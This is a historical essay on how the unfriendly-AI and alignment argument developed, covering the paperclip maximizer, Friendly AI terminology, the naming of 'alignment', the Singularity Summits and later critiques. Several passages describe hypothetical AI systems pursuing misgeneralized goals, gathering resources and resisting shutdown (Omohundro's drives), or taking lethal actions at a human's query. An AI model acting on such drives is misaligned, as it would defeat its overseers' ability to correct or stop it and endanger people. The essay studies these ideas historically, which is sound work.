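The larger disagreement is over what the example is meant to teach. Suppose a factory owner tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does exactly that. The owner chose a bad goal or stated a reasonable one badly, which AI researchers now call a failure of *outer* alignment.

Suppose that the builders never mention paperclips. They try to teach the machine something sensible, and it behaves well in training, but it has acquired a different goal that also fits what it was taught. Once it is powerful, it looks for the most efficient way to satisfy that goal, which is to make a tiny molecular shape as many times as the available matter allows. The shape happens to look like a paperclip. Researchers call this a failure of *inner* alignment. More careful instructions would not have prevented it, because the machine never adopted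 the instructions as its goal.

Yudkowsky says he meant the second story. In December 2018 he described the original idea as a complete failure to align a superintelligence, leaving it with goals that look random to humans.

Yudkowsky's messages from the time only partly support his account. His March 2003 message fits either story. The mannequins in his reply to Hibbard two months later are much closer to the second, even in their tiny size. So he had the idea by then, but he did not illustrate it with paperclips.

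In February 2004, Keith Henson, a subscriber to SL4, suggested on the list that a machine transforming everything into paperclips might start thinking about what they were for. It might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and then reconsider how to hold papers together. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" A mind that wants only paperclips has no use for a better way of holding paper. He added that people who want something besides paperclips should not build "a paperclip optimization process, of course". That remark sounds more like advice about choosing a goal than a warning that the machine might not end up with the goal its builders chose.

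Bostrom's wording was loose enough to fit both stories, since a mistake in designing a goal system could be of either kind. Most readers took the simpler meaning, probably because people do order paperclips from factories. It also helped that Bostrom's version was in a paper that others could cite, while Yudkowsky's was in an archive that Google could not index. The factory story then became a popular browser game, in which the player has to make as many paperclips as possible and buys upgrades until the game practically plays itself. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* traces the idea to Bostrom. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had used the example on his blog in 2012, credited Yudkowsky.

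The edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* entry shows that an early version credited Bostrom's paper. A later editor credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and the credit then moved to Yudkowsky's message on the Extropians list. Editors also replaced the paperclips with "molecular squiggles", to stop people from picturing a factory, and renamed the entry *Squiggle maximizer formerly paperclip maximizer*. The entry now attributes the account of the intended lesson to Yudkowsky, where a previous version stated it as fact. The more cautious wording is right. The renaming is harder to defend, because the factory story is a good warning in its own right and by then millions of people had reason to know it by its old name.

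The formal definition avoids the dispute because it doesn't specify where the goal came from. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The agent counts each paperclip multiplied by the number of seconds it lasts, so one that lasts a hundred seconds is worth a hundred that last one second each. The count is linear, so the billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first and the agent never has enough.

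### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

"Friend" was used in its everyday sense before it took on a technical one. In March 1999 Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that people should build an AI as fast as possible, because the futures in which "AI Powers are our *good friends*" and gently upgrade humans outweighed anyone's chance of getting there alone. He contrasted "AI benevolence" with "AI hostility", which suggested that a machine would have to feel one or the other.

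In *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001), Yudkowsky explained that "Friendly" referred only to how a machine behaved and did not imply copying "the human friendship instincts" into it. He capitalized the F to signal that the word had a special definition, so that readers would not rely on what they knew about friends, and he kept the capital in "unFriendly".

The problem with his definition was that it relied on the ordinary meaning of "friendly". Friendly behaviour was whatever "a human would roughly call 'friendly'". He called the murderous computers of *Terminator 2* and *The Matrix* obviously unFriendly, but thought there might be extenuating circumstances for some killings. He asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a dying patient a lethal injection at the patient's request, which a reader can answer only by using the everyday meaning of the word. His usual quick summary was "the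 elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he admitted would make sense to other humans but not to a young AI.

A capital letter is also an unreliable way to mark a definition, because it can't be heard in speech and doesn't stand out in a title where every word is capitalized. Other people dropped it almost at once. The subject line of the October 2000 thread about the institute's safety plans has "friendly AI" in lowercase, inside quotation marks.

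Even careful readers slipped back into the everyday sense of "friendly". In 2003 Bostrom, citing *Creating Friendly AI*, wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness", with a small f. He defended the idea that it would keep this goal by pointing out that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. His argument, much the same as Yudkowsky's about supergoals in 2000, doesn't need the comparison, and a reader who remembers only the friend will take "friendliness" in the everyday sense, which the capital F was supposed to prevent.

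"Unfriendly" was a worse term, because in ordinary English it means mildly hostile, while the warning was about a machine that would be indifferent. Yudkowsky himself called his paperclip-makers "hostile" in 2003.

#### Who named alignment?

By 2014 the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, was looking for a new name for the problem. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, was looking for one too. Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem", because it suggested a struggle with a machine that already wanted something bad. Yudkowsky had objected to the same picture of master and slave in 2000.

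People who were around at the time disagree about whether Russell coined the term "alignment". In the thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one person recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone had used it publicly. MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's phrase "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. But somebody in the same thread reports asking Russell about this at an event, and says Russell denied coining the name.

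Both accounts could be true if Russell passed on a phrase he had heard. Earlier papers had occasionally described an AI as "aligned with human values", but this was one wording among many. MIRI's first paper to use the new name was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, from 2014.

The term "AI alignment" took several years to prevail. *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces its spread from Russell's essay of November 2014. Yudkowsky adopted the term in 2015. The researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016, though he still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem, and renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* within the next two years. A newsletter and a forum with "alignment" in their names followed in 2018. Wikipedia's editors changed their heading in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

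"Alignment" is a useful term because it doesn't bring a person to mind and it comes in degrees, so an engineer can call a chatbot slightly misaligned without seeming to accuse it of anything. But it doesn't specify what the machine should be aligned with. A contributor to *Don't call it AI alignment* defines it as getting AI systems to produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". By that definition, a machine that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned, though nobody would have called it Friendly. Bostrom's 2003 paper had listed a superintelligence that serves only its makers as a possible failure. The contributor also concedes that Russell and Christiano use the word in narrower senses, so the change of name did not end the confusion about meaning.

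### What the words did for the argument

Anyone who had learned a dozen terms could quickly join an argument on SL4 or LessWrong. Goertzel used "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" to explain in a paragraph why two weeks of quarrelling with Hibbard had gone nowhere. "Paperclips" stood for the claim that intelligence does not bring good goals, and soon also for any worthless thing that a machine might fill the universe with.

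The words also became material for jokes, which helped show who belonged. In *HUMOR*, Yudkowsky (2003) gave SL4 a "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table" for a role-playing game. Players whose AI goes wrong roll three ten-sided dice and look up the total. At 3, the machine treats every spoken request as a literal wish and grants it. At 18, it carries out anything that a majority of the United Nations General Assembly approves, in spirit as well as letter. The two most likely totals, 16 and 17, have some of the mildest results. The AI either explodes and injures people within thirty metres, or announces the transformation of the Earth and nothing happens. Yudkowsky thought the expanded rules for "Seed AI" and "Friendly AI" skill rolls illustrated some serious strategic points. On LessWrong, people called the paperclip machine Clippy, after the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office.

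The language appealed less to outsiders. blakestacey, writing on a forum for critics of the movement, reproduces an exchange in which a reader asked Carl Shulman for a rigorous treatment of "Unfriendly AI". The reader used the term without hesitation and was inclined to agree with Shulman, but had forwarded Yudkowsky's writings to other people and found that "their informality fails to impress".

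The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) had a similar experience with later terms. Yudkowsky had asked which of several statements about unfriendly AI he denied. The first was the "orthogonality thesis", a newer name for the view that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and it came with several restatements. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the other versions "sufficiently jargony" that he could not tell whether he agreed. He assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing, though their meanings differ somewhat. A person could expect the first AIs to be careless of human life and still believe, as Yudkowsky did in 1998, that a superintelligence would discover true morality and act on it.

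More seriously, critics complain that the vocabulary presupposes answers to questions no one has argued about yet. A seed AI, an AI in a box and a paperclip maximizer are each one machine with a single goal. Someone who learns the subject through these terms has already pictured a lone agent that improves itself, and may never consider a world of many systems, firms and owners, with none clearly in charge. Hanson's objection in 2014 was partly of this kind. He wrote that "intelligence" just means an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. If he is right, there may be no single property for a machine to increase. AI Impacts' glossary calls a future in which no one agent controls most resources a "multipolar outcome", but that term comes from the later literature.

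"Maximizer" also implies that a machine's goal is separate from its ability to reach it. The formal definition supports this as a possibility. If a program can predict how many paperclips each action will produce, someone can add an instruction to take the action with the highest number. But the definition gives no reason to expect that real systems will be divided this cleanly, and Henson's machine, which wonders what paperclips are for, lacks that division.

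The complaint describes people's habits fairly, but the words did not stop anyone from disagreeing. The term "soft takeoff" is as old as "hard takeoff", and Hanson could reject the idea of a rapid takeoff more briefly once it had the name "foom". According to LessWrong's entry on squiggles, a paperclip disaster could happen without an intelligence explosion if an already automated society let one fairly ordinary machine take over the rest.

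The plainer terms have lasted best in technical work. Betley and colleagues titled their 2025 paper on insecure code *Emergent Misalignment*. Anthropic called its account of AI in its own research *When AI builds itself*, which nearly defines seed AI without naming it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses a phrase that Yudkowsky arrived at over several years. He wrote "recursive self-enhancement" in 2001 and "recursively self-improving" in the dice table of 2003, and he titled one of his essays in the 2008 debate "Recursive Self-Improvement" (listed in the contents of Hanson and Yudkowsky). He had in mind a single program, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mean a loop that can run through a whole company.

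## How far the claim had travelled by 2009, and how historians and critics explain it

The unfriendly-AI claim spread beyond the lists and blogs through reporters, public events, academic books, and individual readers who had money or were building AI. Reporters covered it as early as 19 April 2001, when the technology news site Wired News published *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), a profile of Yudkowsky, who was 21 and had put an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* online the day before. McCullagh described the danger in one sentence: a computer that became smart enough, and able to harm people through nanotechnology or some unexpected means, might decide that it did not need them or want them around.

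Most of the article is about Yudkowsky himself. McCullagh reported his exam scores, his decision to skip high school and his belief that only he could save the world. He quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he wouldn't be surprised if tomorrow brought "the last sunrise" before the Earth became computing machinery. He also included Yudkowsky's old declaration that if it came to a choice between people and superintelligences, "I'm with Them", although Yudkowsky had told the Extropians five months before the article that he had got over the belief behind it. Yudkowsky therefore appeared to side with the machines he was warning readers about.

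McCullagh asked AI researchers what they thought. One, whom he described as well known but did not name, called the essay "Worthless speculation" and wanted a call when there was running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that building anything reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. He gave no reason to think that making it friendly would be easy, and Yudkowsky had argued that someone could build an intelligent machine without working out how to do so.

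Yudkowsky replied the same day, and *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001) made part of the exchange public. He felt McCullagh had written too much about him and nothing specific enough to interest a cognitive scientist. He thought McCullagh could have intrigued people just by mentioning that a Friendly AI would be friendly because it wanted to be, not because anyone forced it. He was also indignant that people got angry with the institute for having no code when it was begging for the money to write some.

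Yudkowsky got little sympathy from the Extropians when he complained that he now had to go through the "skeptical incredulity" stage again with the outside world. Eugene Leitl sided with the anonymous researcher, and Adrian Tymes, who had once offered to help build part of Yudkowsky's plan, agreed with Leitl.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute had more control over the message at its own events. It held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 until it gave up large public events to concentrate on mathematical research. Timelines Wiki places that change between 2013 and 2015. About 600 people came to the second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007. The libertarian magazine Reason sent its science correspondent, whose article *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) described the arguments at some length.

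Yudkowsky told the audience that believers in the Singularity belonged to three schools. Vinge's school held that nobody could see past the arrival of greater intelligence. Ray Kurzweil's school expected technology to accelerate steadily, and the third followed Good in expecting an intelligence explosion. The unfriendly-AI claim depends mostly on the third. In Kurzweil's future, people gradually turn themselves into superintelligent AIs, so no machine takes over from them. Kurzweil was by far the most famous living spokesman for any of the three schools, and many people in the hall had presumably come for his version.

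The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the talk that did most to advance the claim. He argued that a self-improving AI would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks and would have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. The argument applies even to an AI without an evil goal. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to gather resources and protect itself. Minsky had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2000, using the Goldbach Conjecture as his example, and Yudkowsky had dismissed it as a confusion about subgoals. As a remedy, Omohundro proposed teaching AIs the highest human values, such as love and compassion. Yudkowsky had spent three years attacking roughly the same plan when Hibbard proposed it.

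Others at the Summit disagreed widely. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating in general, since world economic output had grown at about 1.6 percent a year for a century and life expectancy had also risen steadily. Kurzweil replied that he mainly meant information technology and that output figures miss improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, and a far better computer cost half that in 2007. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in under five, but ten years later nobody had built what he had in mind.

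Bailey ended up supporting the Singularity Institute because he rejected the alternatives. He thought that people would build the technology in secret even if society gave it up, and he distrusted governments too much to let them own it all. So he hoped that the institute would make a friendly AI first. An Extropian might have reasoned the same way. The claim had reached a national magazine, but Reason's readers shared much of the Extropians' politics and so were already fairly close to the people who made the claim.

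### Two chapters and a go-between

Academic publishing was slower. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and Hibbard objected to one of them that year. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, and in the two years between draft and print Yudkowsky wrote several hundred blog posts. One chapter surveys the mental biases that distort people's judgment of large risks, and the other discusses AI as both a danger and a possible remedy for other dangers. They follow the same order as his blogging, with errors in reasoning first and AI second.

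The chapters gave other academics something to cite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the theory of AI, includes a short history of the subject that names Yudkowsky, after Vinge, as a key person in popularising the dangers. It cites *Creating Friendly AI* and a work of 2008, evidently the AI chapter. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the large-scale risks from AI, also cites Yudkowsky's 2008 work, alongside Hibbard's 2001 paper and Bostrom's 2014 book. Neither cites the 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky had to defend his views in public for weeks, so someone who traced the idea only through academic references would find little sign of the blogs.

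Yudkowsky had no degree and few other publications of this kind. In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, counted more peer-reviewed papers due that year than the institute had published from 2001 to 2011. Anyone who wanted the claim in a form that universities recognised had to read Bostrom.

Bostrom was unusually well placed to spread the warning. An Extropian himself, he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism more respectable among academics than it was on the list. In 2003 he presented the list's ideas in a standard philosophy paper that cited Yudkowsky's web pages, and after 2004 he became an adviser to the Singularity Institute. According to the *FHI Final Report*, his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford began in 2005 with only three years assured, so the book appeared at about the time that period was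 ending. The 2016 thesis credits both Bostrom and Yudkowsky with bringing the concern into the mainstream media but calls Bostrom's efforts more important. That judgment came two years after his bestseller, *Superintelligence*, and would have been harder to make in 2009.

### Donors and builders

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in February 2006. The donation was a large sum for a small non-profit, but it is poor evidence of what he believed.

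In a May 2011 conversation that he and Holden Karnofsky edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype, said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that this was by far its most important contribution. He put the probability that an AI disaster would kill everyone "in double digits", which gave him the outlook of someone with a terminal disease who will try a treatment even when the odds are poor. He did not single out any blog, but to explain why asking a powerful machine for things is dangerous, he sent Karnofsky a link to Yudkowsky's essay on wishes at its LessWrong address.

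Tallinn found it obvious that intelligence was explosive, because human intelligence had disrupted the planet so much in the last 100,000 years. Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell, was not convinced. He asked why people could not build a machine that only reported what would happen if they took various actions, much as Google Maps plans a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn replied that the danger would return as soon as somebody attached a trivial "master" program that queried the machine for the best action and then took it. For example, the query might be which messages to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

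Karnofsky also doubted that a machine could reach general intelligence by learning. He pointed out that people had written the best chess programs, and that no program had taught itself the game from the rules alone. That was true in 2011, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. His example no longer holds, although chess is much easier to simulate than the world.

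Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part in the same 2011 conversation. He found the question important but rejected the institute's framework. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought this comparison assumed too much understanding, since there might be no bomb, or the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He also found the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they most likely "just won't apply at all" to what actually happened.

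Shane Legg is a less clear case. He was already an AI researcher when he objected to Yudkowsky's smiley-face example in August 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. His comment shows that he was reading Overcoming Bias closely and accepted that a superintelligence might have a bad goal, but not that he got the idea there. Tallinn quoted another AI developer, Moshe Looks of Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

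These few cases are not enough to show how widely the mailing lists and blogs spread the claim, partly because people later remembered those who became important. But by these accounts, the claim reached a few programmers and wealthy technologists before it reached many professors. Even in 2011, Tallinn knew of only two to five groups in the world working on AI safety.

### What the AI researchers concluded

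In 2008 and 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, studied the long-term future of AI. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Goertzel were not among them. The panel met at Asilomar, in California, at the end of February 2009, within days of the first test version of LessWrong.

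The place was a deliberate reminder of 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar to agree on rules for altering genes. Horvitz and Selman warned against taking the comparison far in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The biologists had faced sudden progress and had already paused some of their research, while AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

One of the panel's three groups looked at the pace of AI and how to control it. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explain why they felt comfortable. The other two groups dealt with nearer problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and who is liable when a machine makes a serious mistake.

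The panel left the question slightly open. Its members thought research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could work out how likely each kind was. Hanson had asked Yudkowsky for similar definitions in 1998.

Whether the panel rejected the unfriendly-AI claim is less clear, because the interim report does not state that claim. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as the source of the utopian view and traced the catastrophic one to "popular novels and movies" about people losing control of robots. They mentioned Asimov's laws of robotics but not Friendly AI, and did not discuss the argument that a machine could destroy people while competently pursuing a badly chosen goal. The only reason they gave for the panel's comfort was the field's slow progress. When someone later wrote to ask for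 the panel's reasons, David McAllester, who had chaired one of the groups, said he personally thought an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades should not be dismissed, and that he was trying his very hardest to make it happen.

The panel presented its work to other AI researchers in July 2009. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) advertises a one-hour session at a conference in Pasadena. Ten days later the New York Times ran a John Markoff story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the reverse of what the panel would report in August. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) quotes the article and remarks that the researchers were supposedly looking at near-term problems, not superhuman AI. The researchers and LessWrong's users were not reading each other's work, and LessWrong's users missed the August report when it came out.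 One of them eventually heard of it from a discussion on another site.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 warnings about AI came from outside the field, and that the panel found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he saw a change among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. The panel also had a successor at Stanford, a study meant to last a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the study's origin to the work of 2008–2009.

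### Why these venues had influence

Participants usually said the claim spread because people read the work and found it good. Yudkowsky gave this explanation in his 2001 reply to McCullagh, saying that he had no credentials and relied on "people looking at my present-day work and seeing that it is good". Tallinn's account fits this explanation, as does that of the SL4 member who remembered Yudkowsky gradually winning people over on the list. But Hanson and Goertzel, who had more technical background than most readers, also read the work, and neither accepted its conclusion. The dates fit it poorly too. Yudkowsky had published the essays on wishes and categories by August 2008, and if good arguments were enough, AI researchers might have begun to worry then. By Selman's account, they did so about six years later, after their own systems had improved.

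The AAAI panel had probably never seen those essays, as defenders can point out. If so, the quality of the argument explains why some readers stayed, but not why some people began reading the essays and others didn't.

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors offer an account of that. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Building the community and producing the knowledge reinforce each other, and they studied this in four places:

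- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and goes to work on language models at a technology company.

Part of this fits the record before 2010 very well. Yudkowsky asked Singularitarians to vouch for new members in 1999, and Salamon recruited visiting fellows through LessWrong in 2009. But almost everything around the imaginary student came later. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014. The large fund that Ahmed and her colleagues discuss, from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, followed in 2022. They date the community from the early 2000s, which fits SL4 and the Singularity Institute but leaves out the earlier years when Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians list.

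Shared methods are even harder to find in the early record. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog and an interest in the question, but Hanson trusted growth statistics and Yudkowsky trusted reasoning from causes. At the end of 2008 they argued over what would count as evidence and did not agree. The study describes well how a small circle later became a profession, but it explains less about how the circle formed. It also can't settle whether the warning is true, because a community can recruit members and reinforce their beliefs whether those beliefs are true or false.

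*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the magazine Transformer, puts more weight on distance from universities. It argues that researchers who feared existential risk built their own intellectual world, which freed them from the baggage of academia but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. Yudkowsky's working habits show both effects. He wrote far faster for a blog than for a journal, and few editors in 2007 would have accepted an essay on a time machine that grants wishes. But no referee made him answer Hanson's questions in 1998, or write the short, systematic version of his argument that Goertzel was still asking for in 2010.

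#### TESCREAL and a reply

The harshest account comes from a 2024 paper by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who grouped seven beliefs and movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (the movement around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to spreading through space, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people not yet born.

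Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AI as capable as people came out of this bundle. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and Russian cosmism, and says it has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, draws on their argument and adopts their view that the bundle resembles a religion, with a utopia and an apocalypse.

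The archives support the claim of continuity. Three of the seven names belong to groups in this history, each with its own list or blog, and several people moved from one group to the next. The Singularity Institute began with the aim of building a superintelligence, so the warning did develop alongside the wish to build one. Insiders had also raised something like the religious comparison with Yudkowsky, Vinge in 1998 and Natasha Vita-More in 2000.

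The bundle explains the warning less well. In the 1990s people with these beliefs mostly wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist after he changed his mind about the danger, while Max More, who also remained one, never changed his. An ideology that goes with both positions can't explain why someone holds one of them. Effective altruism and longtermism also got their names after 2009, so they can't have caused anything that happened on SL4. Judging whether eugenics lies behind the whole tradition would require studying a much longer history than the mailing lists cover.

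Ozy Brennan makes a related objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan thinks the concept is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that the future will become very strange very soon. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. It doesn't follow that Yudkowsky and Andreessen have the same programme. Brennan accuses Torres of treating everyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as if they held them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

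Brennan also thinks that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever their philosophy. Brennan is mostly right about the claim itself, which needs no special concern for future people because everyone now alive would die too. But this view oversimplifies how people came to their estimates. Someone who has spent ten years on a mailing list where superintelligence is an ordinary topic will probably find it easier to believe that it is coming.

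### If the venues had not existed

The idea would have survived without the mailing lists and blogs. *TASRA* lists the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920, and later Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Good. In 1960 Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried whether "the purpose put into the machine" would match what people really wanted. Minsky wrote in 1984 that the slightest careless design could lead very powerful machines to put their goals ahead of their makers'. Muehlhauser recalled that Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine struck him before he had heard of transhumanism or the Singularity.

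The AAAI panel would probably also have met without the mailing lists. Some of its members thought that non-experts felt a sense of urgency about the subject of their study, and Horvitz and Selman gave the example of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the film of it. Kurzweil had his own audience. If Selman was right that working machine perception changed researchers' minds, some of them would presumably have started to worry around 2014 even without the lists.

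The earlier writers' warnings had not led anyone to work on the problem full time. In 1970 Good proposed an association to discuss the dangers of machine superintelligence, but for decades nobody founded one. Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, and in the same passage that people had little choice but to rush ahead. The lists brought together the founders and first funders of the Singularity Institute, and gave Bostrom much of his early material. Without the lists, there might well have been no organisation for Tallinn to hear from, and AI researchers who became uneasy in 2014 would have had fewer arguments to draw on.

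The last step of the claim, that no other danger matters as much, is the part most likely to have been missing without these lists and blogs. Wiener and Minsky did not rank AI above nuclear war. That ranking took people who already compared ways humanity could end, as the Extropians did in July 1993. This is guesswork. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) calls LessWrong one of many "hubs" for talk about runaway AI, and people at another hub might have made the same claim under other names.

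### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated AI online, with an introduction by Peter Voss. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports on the recording. Its reporter is openly transhumanist.

Yudkowsky defended the claim in the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. Nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's language models well enough to know why they do what they do, and he thinks a superintelligence built by such methods would inevitably cause human extinction. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that break it. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war. In 2003 he told Hibbard that Congress could not understand how little it knew about AI,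 but he has since moved much closer to Hibbard's view that safety needs governments.

More answered that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help prevent it, so not building it is also risky. Yudkowsky demanded a design that works the first time, but other speakers preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, each covering gaps in the others. They also hoped for a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines. Sandberg had trusted in rivals and countermeasures in 1998, and More had expected a surge lasting years or decades. The speakers also returned to the question of who invented the paperclip maximizer, and Sandberg said it might have been him.

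These four have had more than 25 years to hear one another out. "We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the others. "We're not aligned." Their continued disagreement counts against the theory that good arguments win over able readers, whichever side has them. They also began with nearly the same hopes for technology, so a common ideology doesn't explain the split.
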